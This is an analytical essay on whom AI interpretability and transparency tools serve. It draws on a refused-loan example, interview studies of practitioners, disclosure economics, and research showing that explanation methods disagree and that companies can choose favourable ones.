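# Whose interests interpretability and transparency tools serve

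## The tools, the parties and how to tell whom a tool serves

Interpretability and transparency tools are methods and documents that give people information about how an artificial intelligence (AI) system turns an input into an output, why it produced a particular answer, what its builders tested and where it fails. Some are mathematical procedures that run on the model itself, and others are texts that a company writes and publishes. Their advocates usually defend them as good for everyone, meaning the companies that build AI, the officials who regulate it, the people who use it and the people it affects.

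That defence assumes that the same information helps all of them. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), a workshop paper on machine learning, disputes this, arguing that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. An engineer and a rejected borrower can look at the same chart, and perhaps only the engineer learns anything useful from it. Even a borrower who understands an explanation may never find out that the bank picked it because it was hard to dispute.

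### What each tool gives its reader

The simplest tool is an interpretable model, one plain enough for a person to read directly. A bank might score loan applications by adding points for income, existing debts and years in the same job. Anyone with the table of points has the actual rule and can work out any decision by hand. Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, recount the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should always rest on such models.

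Many companies use models far too complicated for that, so they turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) formalise the procedure in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. The model is a function *f* that takes a list of numbers *x* describing a person (age, income and so on, often dozens or hundreds of entries) and returns a decision *y* = *f*(*x*). The explanation method takes *x* and *y*, queries *f* as many times as necessary, and returns an account of that one decision rather than of *f* as a whole.

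Two kinds of explanation are common. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output, typically shown as a bar chart with one bar per input. It might show, for example, that Mr Smith's low income counted towards the refusal of his loan. The best-known attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. A counterfactual explanation finds the nearest alternative *x′* at which the decision changes and reports how it differs from *x*. For example, Mr Smith would have had the loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher. Both methods give the reader a statement about the model, not the model itself. Bordt and colleagues consider this one of the methods' attractions, since a company can explain any model, however complex, without disclosing it.

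Interpretability researchers examine the activity inside a neural network while it computes an answer. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the AI company Anthropic reports experiments with two tools for this, activation oracles and attribution graphs. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Attribution graphs are diagrams of how a model's internal components influence one another to produce an output. Such work requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If a developer keeps the weights private, everyone except its own researchers sees only the findings it writes up.

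The write-up usually appears in a model card, a published document on a model's uses, tests and limits. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page links to about fifty of them. Major releases come with a longer form, the system card. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models, puts its length at more than 200 pages. A clearer tool doesn't necessarily serve the public. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, notes that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets its recipient's need. For example, a table of points doesn't tell an applicant whether the bank may lawfully count postcodes.

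### One refused loan, five parties

Suppose a bank refuses a loan using a model it bought from a software vendor. The vendor is the developer. The bank is the deployer and also the explanation provider, because it chooses what to tell the applicant. The loan officer who reads the model's score is the user. The applicant, who never uses the software, is the affected person. A regulator supervises the bank.

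| Party | Wants to know | Would rather others did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Where the model errs, and which change to data or design would fix it | How the model works (rivals, and to some extent the bank); its weak spots (future customers) |
| Bank | Whether the model predicts defaults better than the old method, and whether it invites lawsuits | The pass mark and the weight of each input (applicants); signs of unequal treatment (applicants' lawyers, the regulator) |
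| Loan officer | Whether to rely on this score for this person, and what to say to them | How often they simply follow the score (managers) |
| Applicant | Why the bank refused, whether the reason is lawful, what would change the answer | Private matters with no bearing on the loan, and perhaps some that do bear on it |
| Regulator | Whether refusals across thousands of applications break the law | Which banks and practices it will examine next |

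The table is a simplification. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises schemes that sort people by role alone, because one person can hold several roles, and an auditor may want the same fine detail as an engineer without having an engineer's training. Still, roles predict much of what people ask for. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a paper on the design of explanations, divides the audience into developers, validators, operators and subjects. According to the paper, developers need explanations that are technically faithful and finely detailed, while the subjects of a decision need ones accessible enough to help them seek a different result.

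Interviews support this, but they leave out the most important group, people in the position of the refused applicant. For *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (2024), Balayn, Corti and colleagues spoke to 71 people at ten private organisations who build or use large language models, and to some of those systems' end-users. Developers and quality assessors wanted technical information, such as design decisions and the model's confidence in an output. Product managers and designers stressed telling customers enough to win their acceptance. The interviewees also named business secrets, the danger of helping attackers and the confidentiality of clients' data as obstacles to disclosure. Several deployers admitted that they did not know what harms their systems could cause and so could not ask the right questions. The researchers found the interviewees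 through their professional networks, and all of them develop or use the systems. This fits a wider pattern in which engineers are the main users of explanations.

The five parties do share a strong interest in reducing errors. If the model mixes up two people with the same name, the applicant loses a loan, the bank loses a good customer, the vendor's reputation suffers and the regulator receives a complaint. An explanation that exposes the mix-up helps all of them. Claims that transparency serves everyone are most convincing in cases like this.

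In other cases the parties' interests conflict. The detail the bank needs to examine the vendor's model properly would also help a competitor copy it. The vendor's sales staff want the documentation to emphasise the model's strengths, while the bank's buyer wants to know its weaknesses. If postcodes drive the refusals, and postcodes track ethnicity, evidence of this would help a refused applicant and expose the bank to liability. An applicant who learns that closing a credit card raises the score can close one without becoming any more likely to repay, and the bank bears the loss if they default. One applicant's interest in fair treatment can also conflict with other applicants' privacy, because finding out whether the bank treated that person unfairly requires someone to look through thousands of other people's files.

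### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Bordt and colleagues build their argument on this divergence. They call a setting cooperative when everyone involved has the same goal. Engineers debugging their own model share a goal, and so, mostly, do a company developing a skin-cancer detector and the doctors who will use it, since the company gains nothing by misleading them. A setting is adversarial when the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. The standard example is a refused loan. The bank can foresee that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give one that nobody can contest, whether or not it is accurate.

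Legislators ask for explanations so that people can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. Each of those purposes requires a true explanation. An applicant who contests a false reason wastes the effort, and one who tries to fix it may save for two years and be no closer to a loan. Repeated dealings between humans give some protection, because an expert who keeps offering bad explanations loses credibility, but a loan applicant gets only one letter. Several defensible explanations usually exist for the same decision, so the bank can choose one that suits it without lying. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations, whatever their value in the laboratory, cannot fulfil the law's purposes in adversarial settings.

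The distinction between cooperative and adversarial explanations is useful, but it describes the relationship between the parties, not the tool. The same SHAP chart is cooperative when a vendor's engineer uses it and adversarial when it appears in a letter to the applicant, so a method's good record in the first setting is weak evidence that it will work in the second. The firm that builds a model and the firm that uses it can also be opponents. Bordt and colleagues treat them as a single "creator" because their interests typically align, but that seems too hasty when a bank buys its model from a vendor. The vendor has reasons to hide the model's weaknesses from the bank, which must answer for them. The consultancy FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* summarises the position of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that lenders owe applicants their reasons even when a third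 party provided the model. So the bank may receive an adversarial explanation from its vendor and then pass one on to its customer.

Most real relationships also mix the two. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and to that extent its interests match those of a creditworthy applicant.

### Four tests

One way to judge a tool is by the quality of what it conveys. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, ask for information that people can understand, that bears on what they themselves have observed of the system, and that is honest. These are sensible standards. The trouble is that a recipient often cannot tell whether an explanation meets the last of them, and Mei and colleagues themselves concede that companies may profit from falling short of it. It is easier to find out who controls the tool, and four tests get at that:

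1. Who chooses its content?
2. Who may see it?
3. Who can check it?
4. Who can act on it?

A tool serves a party to the extent that the answers to these tests include that party or someone on its side. The tests can give different answers for the same tool, and those differences are often the most informative result.

The first example is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), an eight-page document whose content the company chooses. Its "Known Limitations" section has three sentences, which state that the model may hallucinate as other such models do, that it may at times be slow or time out, and that its knowledge stops at January 2025. The card reports internal safety results only as changes from the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as 3.1% on safety with image inputs, so a reader can't tell how often the model breaks the company's safety policies. The company's own reviewers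 examined the losses and judged them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or not egregious. The card also reports that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tests and reached an internal alert threshold. These results are unlikely to help sell the model, so it would be unfair to call the card an advertisement.

A company that chooses what a model card says also chooses when to publish it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card and told reporters on 2 April 2025 that one was "forthcoming". It still hadn't published one a week later, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025).

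Anyone may see the card, so it does very well on the second test. Its intended readers are a narrower group. Google DeepMind hopes that the information will "empower developers", and its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) names developers as the people for whom it writes model cards. The result on checking is mixed. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks, but the card does not include the prompts behind the internal safety tests. Outsiders can also record what is missing, though this does not supply the information. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asked which of the company's products supply the most user data for training, and its *Google Transparency Report* gave the answer a score of zero. More is possible when the developer cooperates, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a later model, has sections on independent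 external safety testing.

A firm deciding whether to build on Gemini can act on what it reads in Gemini's model card by choosing another model or adding its own safeguards. If our vendor had built its loan software on Gemini, the card would be somewhat useful to the vendor, slightly useful to the bank, and useless to the applicant, who would learn nothing from it about the refusal.

The result is different for the loan explanation. US law requires lenders to explain refusals, and the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample notices. Form C-1 has a section for the "principal reason(s)", which the lender must always complete. The lender chooses the content too, within limits. It may design its own form, and the CFPB allows it to write "length of residence" where "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. For applications processed by a scoring system, the CFPB's *Sample Form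 C-3* (2022) states that the application did not earn enough points. A lender can also give no reasons at first. Under the CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022), the applicant has 60 days to ask for them, and the lender then has 30 days to reply.

In 2023 the CFPB tightened the first test for lenders that use AI, advising that they could not tick a reason from the sample checklist unless it was specific and accurate. That advice may no longer carry much weight, because the agency withdrew a number of guidance documents in May 2025, many of them on the same body of law, according to the law firm Steptoe's *CFPB withdraws guidance on immigrant fair lending*. The sample forms were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to the copy on the reference site CustomsMobile.

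The applicant sees the notice and can show it to a lawyer. But each applicant sees only one notice, and discrimination is a pattern across many. The notice is weakest on checking. The applicant can verify that the bank has the right income figure, but not that income was the reason, which would require access to the model or to a large number of other decisions. The notice does much better than the model card on the fourth test. Although the applicant is the party least able to check the explanation, they can do the most with it: correct a mistake, pay down a debt, complain, or try another bank.

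### Capture, honest failure and legitimate secrecy

An oversight tool or body is captured when it comes to serve the party it exists to oversee. The term comes from the study of regulation, where it describes agencies that end up working for the industries they supervise. A tool that never had an oversight purpose cannot be captured, so there is nothing suspicious about a vendor using SHAP to debug its own model for profit. Capture can also happen without anyone intending it. If the bank's staff settle, over many letters, on the reasons that draw the fewest complaints, the refusal notice will come to protect the bank. Disclosure alone can have a similar effect. Larsson and colleagues describe a critique of "transparency washing", in which attention to transparency draws scrutiny away from the concentration of power.

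An unhelpful or false explanation is not in itself evidence of capture. Bordt and colleagues give a medical example in which everyone wants the right answer and nobody hides anything. Smoking causes a disease, but the patients' data include age and blood pressure and not smoking. The explanation method can only use those data, so it may identify age as the cause. The same could happen to a borrower whose one bad year had a cause that the application form had no field for.

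Telling honest error from capture usually takes more than one case. Honest errors should sometimes embarrass the provider and sometimes flatter it, whereas errors under capture should mostly flatter it. Even that pattern is not conclusive, because companies probably notice the errors that hurt them sooner. A published change log lets outsiders count the corrections in each direction, but a single correction reveals little. The log in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) includes two corrections from 25 June 2026. In one, Anthropic changed its summary of the model's alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match a later section of the card. In the other, it admitted having described a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the test in question. The first correction favours Anthropic and the second does not, and both look like ordinary slips.

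Secrecy is not proof of capture either. Larsson and colleagues list legally accepted reasons for it: protecting a competitive advantage, preventing people from gaming a system, keeping attackers out, and guarding the personal data used in training. They add that the same legal devices can conceal discrimination or abuse of a dominant market position. Outsiders can't tell the two uses apart, so the practical test is whether somebody with no stake in the secret can examine what is being withheld. A bank that keeps its pass mark from applicants has a fair claim to legitimate secrecy if it opens the model to a supervisor who is bound to confidentiality and has the power to intervene. If it shuts out the supervisor too, others have only its word that the secrecy is legitimate. Larsson and colleagues find support for giving supervisors this kind of access among legal scholars and in the draft of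 the European Union's AI Act, which gave authorities access to source code. They also report that a critic called the draft's figure for enforcement resources, between one and 25 extra full-time staff per member state, "dangerously optimistic".

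## Interviews: who uses explanations inside organisations

Whether an explanation reaches a loan applicant depends on people inside the companies that build and use the model. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty such people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. They found that engineers were the main audience for explanations and mostly used them to debug their own models.

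### The picture in 2020

The study had two parts. In the first, the start-up Fiddler Labs led about twenty interviews with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explanation tools yet, and asked what they would want them for. The second, more important part covered roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations that had some experience of explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. About half of the interviewees were research scientists or engineers, and a third were executives.

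Feature attribution was by far the most common method, usually in the form of Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed, and here they divide the model's output among its inputs in the same way. The exact calculation takes roughly twice as long with each added input, so companies use approximations. In their conference slides, Bhatt and colleagues remark that SHAP is popular "only due to convenience". The paper lists eight deployments, and none gave its explanations mainly to the people the model had judged. Engineers received them in five deployments, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three.

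One of the eight is close to our refused loan. A company that the paper calls Organisation A supplies explanations to lenders. Before launch, the lender's risk analysts look through the Shapley values to check that the model relies on the factors a human would use. Loan officers see them too. Customer support staff can even draw on them to tell a customer that, for example, age accounted for 55% of a decision. But borrowers did not see the explanations themselves, though Organisation A hoped to show them eventually. The material for a fuller answer already existed inside the bank. (A borrower who learned that age made up 55% of the decision might well ask whether the bank may count age at all.)

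Some companies tried to give explanations to people outside the organisation but failed for technical reasons. An insurance business wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow and kept returning the same few outliers for everybody. Other organisations held explanations back so that an expert could vet each one first, because attributions can pick up coincidences in the data. Three worried about privacy, since explanations can reveal details about the model or the people in its training data. Many had never decided what their explanations were for. Most of this seems to reflect real difficulties rather than organisations using explanations to serve themselves.

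Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found a similar pattern in interviews with 22 people at 20 companies. They sort the people around a model into builders, "breakers" (domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for faults) and consumers, who were often employees of the same company. Their interviews also show explanations being used to win over colleagues. A data scientist in banking described giving plots to the internal audit, legal and fair-lending teams until they trusted the modelling team's work. This trust gave the team more freedom in its choice of models and lighter monitoring: "it became a means to allow that sort of flexibility". The team may have earned that trust, but its reviewers relaxed their oversight based on evidence the builders had supplied, which is one way capture could begin.

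The same study reports that when a bank refuses a loan, its sales staff are often keener than the customer to know why, because they want to turn the refusal into a sale. This gives the applicant something like an ally inside the bank, but only as long as a sale is possible, and the sales staff have little reason to find out whether the refusal was lawful.

### Why explanations stay inside

Debugging has an immediate benefit for the team, because an engineer who finds a fault can fix it and show a better accuracy score. Helping a customer understand a refusal does not improve any number the team reports. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, drew on 52 survey respondents and seven interviewees. The 48 respondents who ranked twelve motives for working on transparency put debugging and accuracy first and legal compliance and audits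 last. Everyone in the sample worked on transparency in some way, so colleagues who did not probably cared less about it.

The interviewees' leaders felt little pressure to be transparent. One interviewee's management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Staff could discuss ethics, but the discussion could not lead to a decision that would hurt the business. Of the 52 survey respondents, 21 had only an advisory role in decisions about AI.

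Practitioners also see risks in disclosure. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Nine of the 14 said that explanations had to be traded off against security and privacy. One, who had worked on detecting fraudulent car-insurance claims, pointed out that giving a detailed reason for flagging a claim would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. That is a good reason to withhold the detail from fraudsters, but it hardly justifies telling honest claimants nothing, and the same interviewee accepted that some explanation might still be necessary. Other interviewees mentioned confidential algorithms and legal liability. In the Mozilla study, respondents worried about intellectual property, and one interviewee feared public scrutiny and damage to the company's reputation.

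The evidence for blaming the lawyers is thin. Most of what these studies record about legal risk comes second-hand from technical staff. Where legal and compliance teams do appear, in Hong and colleagues' interviews, they demand explanations from the builders.

Another reason, which may matter more, is that nobody has the job of explaining things to the affected person. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky asked what affected people currently receive and got one answer, which was that these people generally cannot debug a system. None of the 26 respondents to that part of the survey described giving anything to watchdogs, and none was working on information for the general public. An unanswered survey question doesn't prove that a company sends nothing, since American lenders, for example, must send refusal notices whether or not their engineers know about them. But the respondents were the people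 working on transparency, and explaining things to affected people was apparently not part of their work.

The language-model business has the same gap, with more companies in between. Quality assessors told Balayn and colleagues that they needed information about customers and end-users to test for social bias, but could not get it from their place in the supply chain. In that study, 53% of interviewees mentioned wanting to know about a model's design decisions, and 2% about its performance on measures of fairness. In the German study, practitioners used LIME and Shapley values for technical and legal audiences but had no standard method for end-users. Ten of the 14 said they struggled to communicate with people who lacked technical training. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), which draws on case studies, treats explanation as teamwork. Someone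 has to convey it to the people affected, and the organisation has to give its staff time to do this. If a company does neither, its customers can remain uninformed even when its explanation software is excellent.

### What had changed by 2025

Newer interviews suggest that the reasons for explaining have shifted. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on software that processes text, between December 2023 and September 2024. By their classification, 13 of the 15 wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's outputs, and nine gave only reasons of this kind. The category is loose, since it includes people who just wanted to understand their model, and three of the nine also talked about debugging.

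Justification can mean reassuring a buyer. A data scientist at a small AI consultancy said some clients feared models that gave no reasons, and that explanations would "remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". Whether this serves the client depends on whether the explanation is accurate, and the people who produce explanations have doubts about that. SHAP and LIME were still the most popular methods in this group, and 11 of the 15 said the methods they used did not meet their goals. In the Mozilla survey, none of the 19 people who answered a question about trust fully trusted such methods, and 63% distrusted them.

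In finance, regulators have become an important audience for explanations. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals between April and November 2025. Most treated compliance as a precondition for discussing a system's other merits. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a product would not get approval without explainability, and another interviewee said that explanations were "for the regulator mostly". The consultant also said that developers and auditors get the technical detail, while the customer gets a line such as "no, because your balance is too low". A reason that short can be quite useful if it is true, but it is as hard to check as a refusal notice.

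Part of this apparent change comes from whom the researchers asked. Bhatt and colleagues found in 2020 that financial firms put every model through an internal audit because regulators required it, so a study of finance alone was likely to find compliance near the top. There is also some evidence from other industries. Four of the 14 practitioners in Habiba and colleagues' study named the law as a driver of explainability, and two of those four worked in the car industry. Regulation has probably added to the audience for explanations without displacing the engineers.

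Where regulation is weaker, developers get few questions about their models. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees said of the local regime, "I don't really get the questions." Another had built an opaque credit model for a bank in Asia from data such as app logins and cash-machine use. The bank's business staff wanted to understand the model but couldn't make sense of the SHAP plots, so the interviewee translated them into plain categories by hand. Across these studies, explanations seem to go to whoever can stop or delay the model: the engineer's manager, the audit team, the client, the regulator. Refused applicants can't do that, so they are the last to get an explanation.

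### The people missing from the interviews

None of these samples is random, because the researchers mostly found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals. People interested in explanation were also more likely to agree. Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 experts, and 14 were willing to take part. Only 19 of the 52 people in the Mozilla survey finished it. The bias towards interested people probably strengthens the main finding, because companies that care about explanation should be the most likely to offer it to their customers, and few of them did. But interviewing mainly engineers would weaken the finding, because the transcripts would then mostly describe engineers' uses.

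Self-reporting is another source of distortion. In the Mozilla survey, 15 of 16 respondents said their organisations involved end-users in design and testing, but only about half of those asked reported any internal assessment of the system's impact on people. At least one of these answers is probably not entirely accurate.

The interview studies include almost none of the people affected by the decisions being explained. Evite and colleagues name the public as one of three groups that rely on explanations in finance but leave it out of their study. Balayn and colleagues did include end-users, but judging by their percentages, these were about 2% of the sample, or one or two of 71 people. The interviews are therefore good evidence of where explanations go inside companies but very weak evidence of what a refused applicant would want from an explanation. They also contain little about the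 methods frontier AI companies use to examine a model's internal activity, which are known mainly from those companies' own records.

### When debugging helps people who never see it

Explanations can also benefit people who never see them. A patient in intensive care gains a great deal from a model that doesn't misjudge critical cases, and a physician interviewed by Hong and colleagues was checking a mortality-prediction model for this kind of "catastrophic misclassification". Drivers likewise benefit when someone catches mistakes in a model that monitors their faces for signs such as drowsiness. At one company that does this, described by Bhatt and colleagues, engineers noticed that a detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile.

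Fixing a model sometimes helps the affected person more than explaining it. Another of Hong and colleagues' interviewees described building a rule into a model so that better grades or a better law-school admission test score could never count against anyone. Each candidate gets this protection without having to ask for it. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky make the related point that car buyers rely on standards bodies and regulators instead of assessing each car's safety themselves.

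This defence of internal debugging is sound when the error also hurts the company and the company can see it. The mix-up between two people with the same name meets both conditions, but many lending errors don't meet the second. A bank that wrongly approves a borrower sees the default in its accounts, but it never finds out that it wrongly refused someone, because that person never had a loan to repay. Engineers who debug against recorded outcomes will therefore tend to find the mistakes that hurt the bank and miss the ones that hurt applicants.

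The defence fails when the error is profitable. Suppose an insurer's model overestimates the accident risk of drivers who rarely compare prices, and adds 100 euros to their annual premiums. If there are 50,000 of them and they all stay, the error earns the insurer 5 million euros a year. An engineer might spot it on a SHAP chart, but correcting it would lose the company money. In a firm where ethical discussion may not lead to a decision that is bad for business, the error will probably go uncorrected. The insurer might even use the chart to find other customers it could overcharge.

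A subtler version of the problem arises when the model works as designed but the design favours the company. Of the 25 respondents to a question in the Mozilla survey, 32% thought that the measure their system optimised differed from its stated goal, or otherwise doubted that it was appropriate. One concern was that a system could do as well as possible on its measure and still not give end-users the best result. Debugging such a system makes it better at optimising the wrong measure. The Asian bank's credit model is harder to judge. It increased the bank's credit-card customers by 40% and brought in about $5 million in transactions. Many of the new cardholders may have been glad of the credit, but the interview covers only the bank's results, not how the cardholders fared. None of the other studies tracked how repairs to a model affected the people it judged, so nobody knows how often debugging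 benefits them.

Even a good repair usually comes too late for the person whose case exposed the fault. An applicant refused in March benefits from a correction engineers make to the model in June only if someone reopens the file. To get it reopened, the applicant needs a reason for the refusal that they can dispute.

Law can change which errors are profitable. A data engineer at a major bank told Hong and colleagues that designing a model's inputs with the compliance team made it easier to win that team's trust later. The engineer also said that a biased model would mean "a lot of legal problems down the road". Applicants gained from that caution without seeing any explanation, but only because the bank expected someone outside to notice any bias and act on it.

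## Formal results: what a party that controls the explanation will show

Companies sometimes publish unflattering information even when no law requires it. The economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) explained why. They reasoned that buyers treat silence as a bad sign, so almost every seller does better by revealing its quality than by hiding it. If this held for AI, it would matter much less who controls an explanation. Our bank would volunteer the truth about its loan model, because applicants and regulators would assume something worse if it kept quiet.

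### Why silence can be expensive

Suppose the quality of firms' products is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each firm knows its own product's quality and can prove it for free or stay silent, but it can't lie. Buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth.

If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, the average. A firm with a quality of 90 would then gain by proving it, and so would every other firm above 50. Once those firms disclose, buyers realise that the silent ones lie between 0 and 50, and pay them only 25. Now the firms above 25 have a reason to disclose, then those above 12.5, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling.

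Disclosure stops early if it costs something. Suppose proof costs 10, and let *q* be the quality of a firm that does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. The silent firms range from 0 to *q*, so buyers pay them the average, *q*/2. The firm at *q* would keep *q* − 10 if it disclosed. Setting *q* − 10 = *q*/2 gives *q* = 20, so firms below 20 stay silent.

Disclosure also stops early if some of the audience is too trusting. If proof is free again, but half the buyers take silence to mean average quality and pay 50 while the other half reason correctly and pay *q*/2, a silent firm receives 25 + *q*/4 on average. Setting *q* = 25 + *q*/4 gives *q* of about 33, so a third of the firms stay silent. The trusting buyers pay 50 for products worth about 17 on average. With both costly proof and trusting buyers, the threshold rises to about 47, and nearly half the firms stay silent.

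AI disclosure departs from this model in several ways, most seriously in the lack of proof. A carmaker can prove a car's fuel consumption with a test that others can repeat. The public benchmark scores on a model card come close to that standard, but a refused applicant can't check whether low income was really the reason. The audience must also know that the firm has the information. Several deployers told Balayn and colleagues that they did not know what harms their systems could cause, so a company may be silent because it doesn't know, and one that does know can pass for one that doesn't. The audience also needs some way to punish silence. A firm choosing between software vendors can buy from the more open one, but a refused applicant isn't buying anything and may not realise that information is missing.

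The risks of disclosure are harder to judge. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) knew of no research showing that explanations had in practice helped competitors copy a model or attackers fool it, so they left both risks out of their own model. Lawsuits are probably the more realistic risk for a bank.

Finally, Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on a single scale on which everyone agrees that 90 is better than 60, and explanations have no such scale. A bank that explains its decision truthfully to an applicant still has to choose which true explanation to give.

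### Two correct explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank calculates its score as 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 30, and the bank refuses the loan. A feature attribution can only measure how much each input contributed by comparing the applicant with somebody else, and the result depends on who that is.

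| Comparison | Income, debt | Score | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicants | 50, 8 | 76 | 2 × (30 − 50) = −40 | −3 × (10 − 8) = −6 |
| Similar applicants who got the loan | 32, 2 | 58 | 2 × (30 − 32) = −4 | −3 × (10 − 2) = −24 |

In each row, the two contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison score, and both calculations are correct. Income is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with average applicants, but debt is the main reason when the comparison is with similar people who got the loan. For a simple weighted sum like this one, SHAP reduces to the same arithmetic.

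Counterfactual explanations leave the bank a similar choice. If the pass mark is 48, the applicant would have passed with an income of 39, with a debt of 4, or with an income of 36 and a debt of 8. All three statements are true, but they are not equally useful. Someone with 6,000 euros in savings could pay off enough debt today, while a raise of 9,000 euros might take years. The bank may still prefer to mention income. If it counted student loans more harshly than its own policy allowed, for example, an explanation about income would draw less attention to the problem.

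Bordt and colleagues built a toy example of the same kind with two population groups. They explained one person's result twice with SHAP, comparing the person first with their own group and then with everyone. The attribution moved almost entirely from one input to the other, although neither the person nor the model had changed. They point out that nobody has settled which comparison group is appropriate in real lending.

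### How often explanation methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 routinely applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods picked out different inputs, ranked them differently or disagreed about whether an input counted for or against an outcome. They accepted that LIME and SHAP produced different numbers, since the two methods use different units. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

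Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these complaints. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of inputs shared by two methods' lists of the *k* most important. If three of the top five inputs appear on both lists, agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions also require the shared inputs to have the same rank, the same direction, or both. The researchers then compared six popular methods on four datasets.

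One dataset came from COMPAS, an American system that scores the risk of reoffending, and contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods did better on feature agreement, which measures how many inputs two methods' lists of five have in common. However, any two lists of five drawn from seven inputs must share at least three, so this score could not fall below 0.6.

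Disagreement was generally greater on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 facts about each, and greater still on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement seems to increase with more inputs and more complicated models, so it may be even greater for lenders' models with hundreds of inputs.

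Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP two-thirds of the time it was on offer, and one rival method only 7% of the time. Many preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was newer, without referring to the explanation in front of them. In about a third of the answers, participants picked the explanation that better matched their intuition. This is worrying because people are supposed to use explanations to check whether a model works as they assume.

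The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners (12 of 14) resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. The sample is small, but nobody in it described an accepted procedure, and only two people proposed checking which explanation was more faithful to the model.

One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that explanation methods disagree less. This could spare engineers some confusion, but it gives an outsider little extra assurance, because the developer controls the amount of disagreement and two methods can agree while both are misleading.

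### What a provider can gain by choosing

In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) consider providers who choose an explanation method for a purpose rather than out of habit. Their example is a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One counterfactual algorithm changed a single entry on the form, about a bank account, while another changed all fourteen, including the applicant's sex. By switching between algorithms, a provider could get any of the fourteen into the explanation.

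Goethals and colleagues group the possible motives under liability, beliefs and profit. A bank that favours one ethnic group could tell a refused applicant that double the income would have secured the loan, which may be true, and never mention that belonging to the favoured group would have done so too. An employer who would rather not hire older people could give young candidates easy advice and older ones advice they can't follow. A hospital might highlight whichever factor points to an expensive treatment, while an insurer highlights one that points to a cheap one. A lender can also choose which interest rate its advice will lead to. In all these cases the explanation itself can be accurate. (Providers can also produce explanations that are deliberately deceptive.)

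Goethals and colleagues do not document a company acting on any of these scenarios. They also mention a more benign motive, that a provider might avoid explanations that reinforce stereotypes, but they doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision for everyone else.

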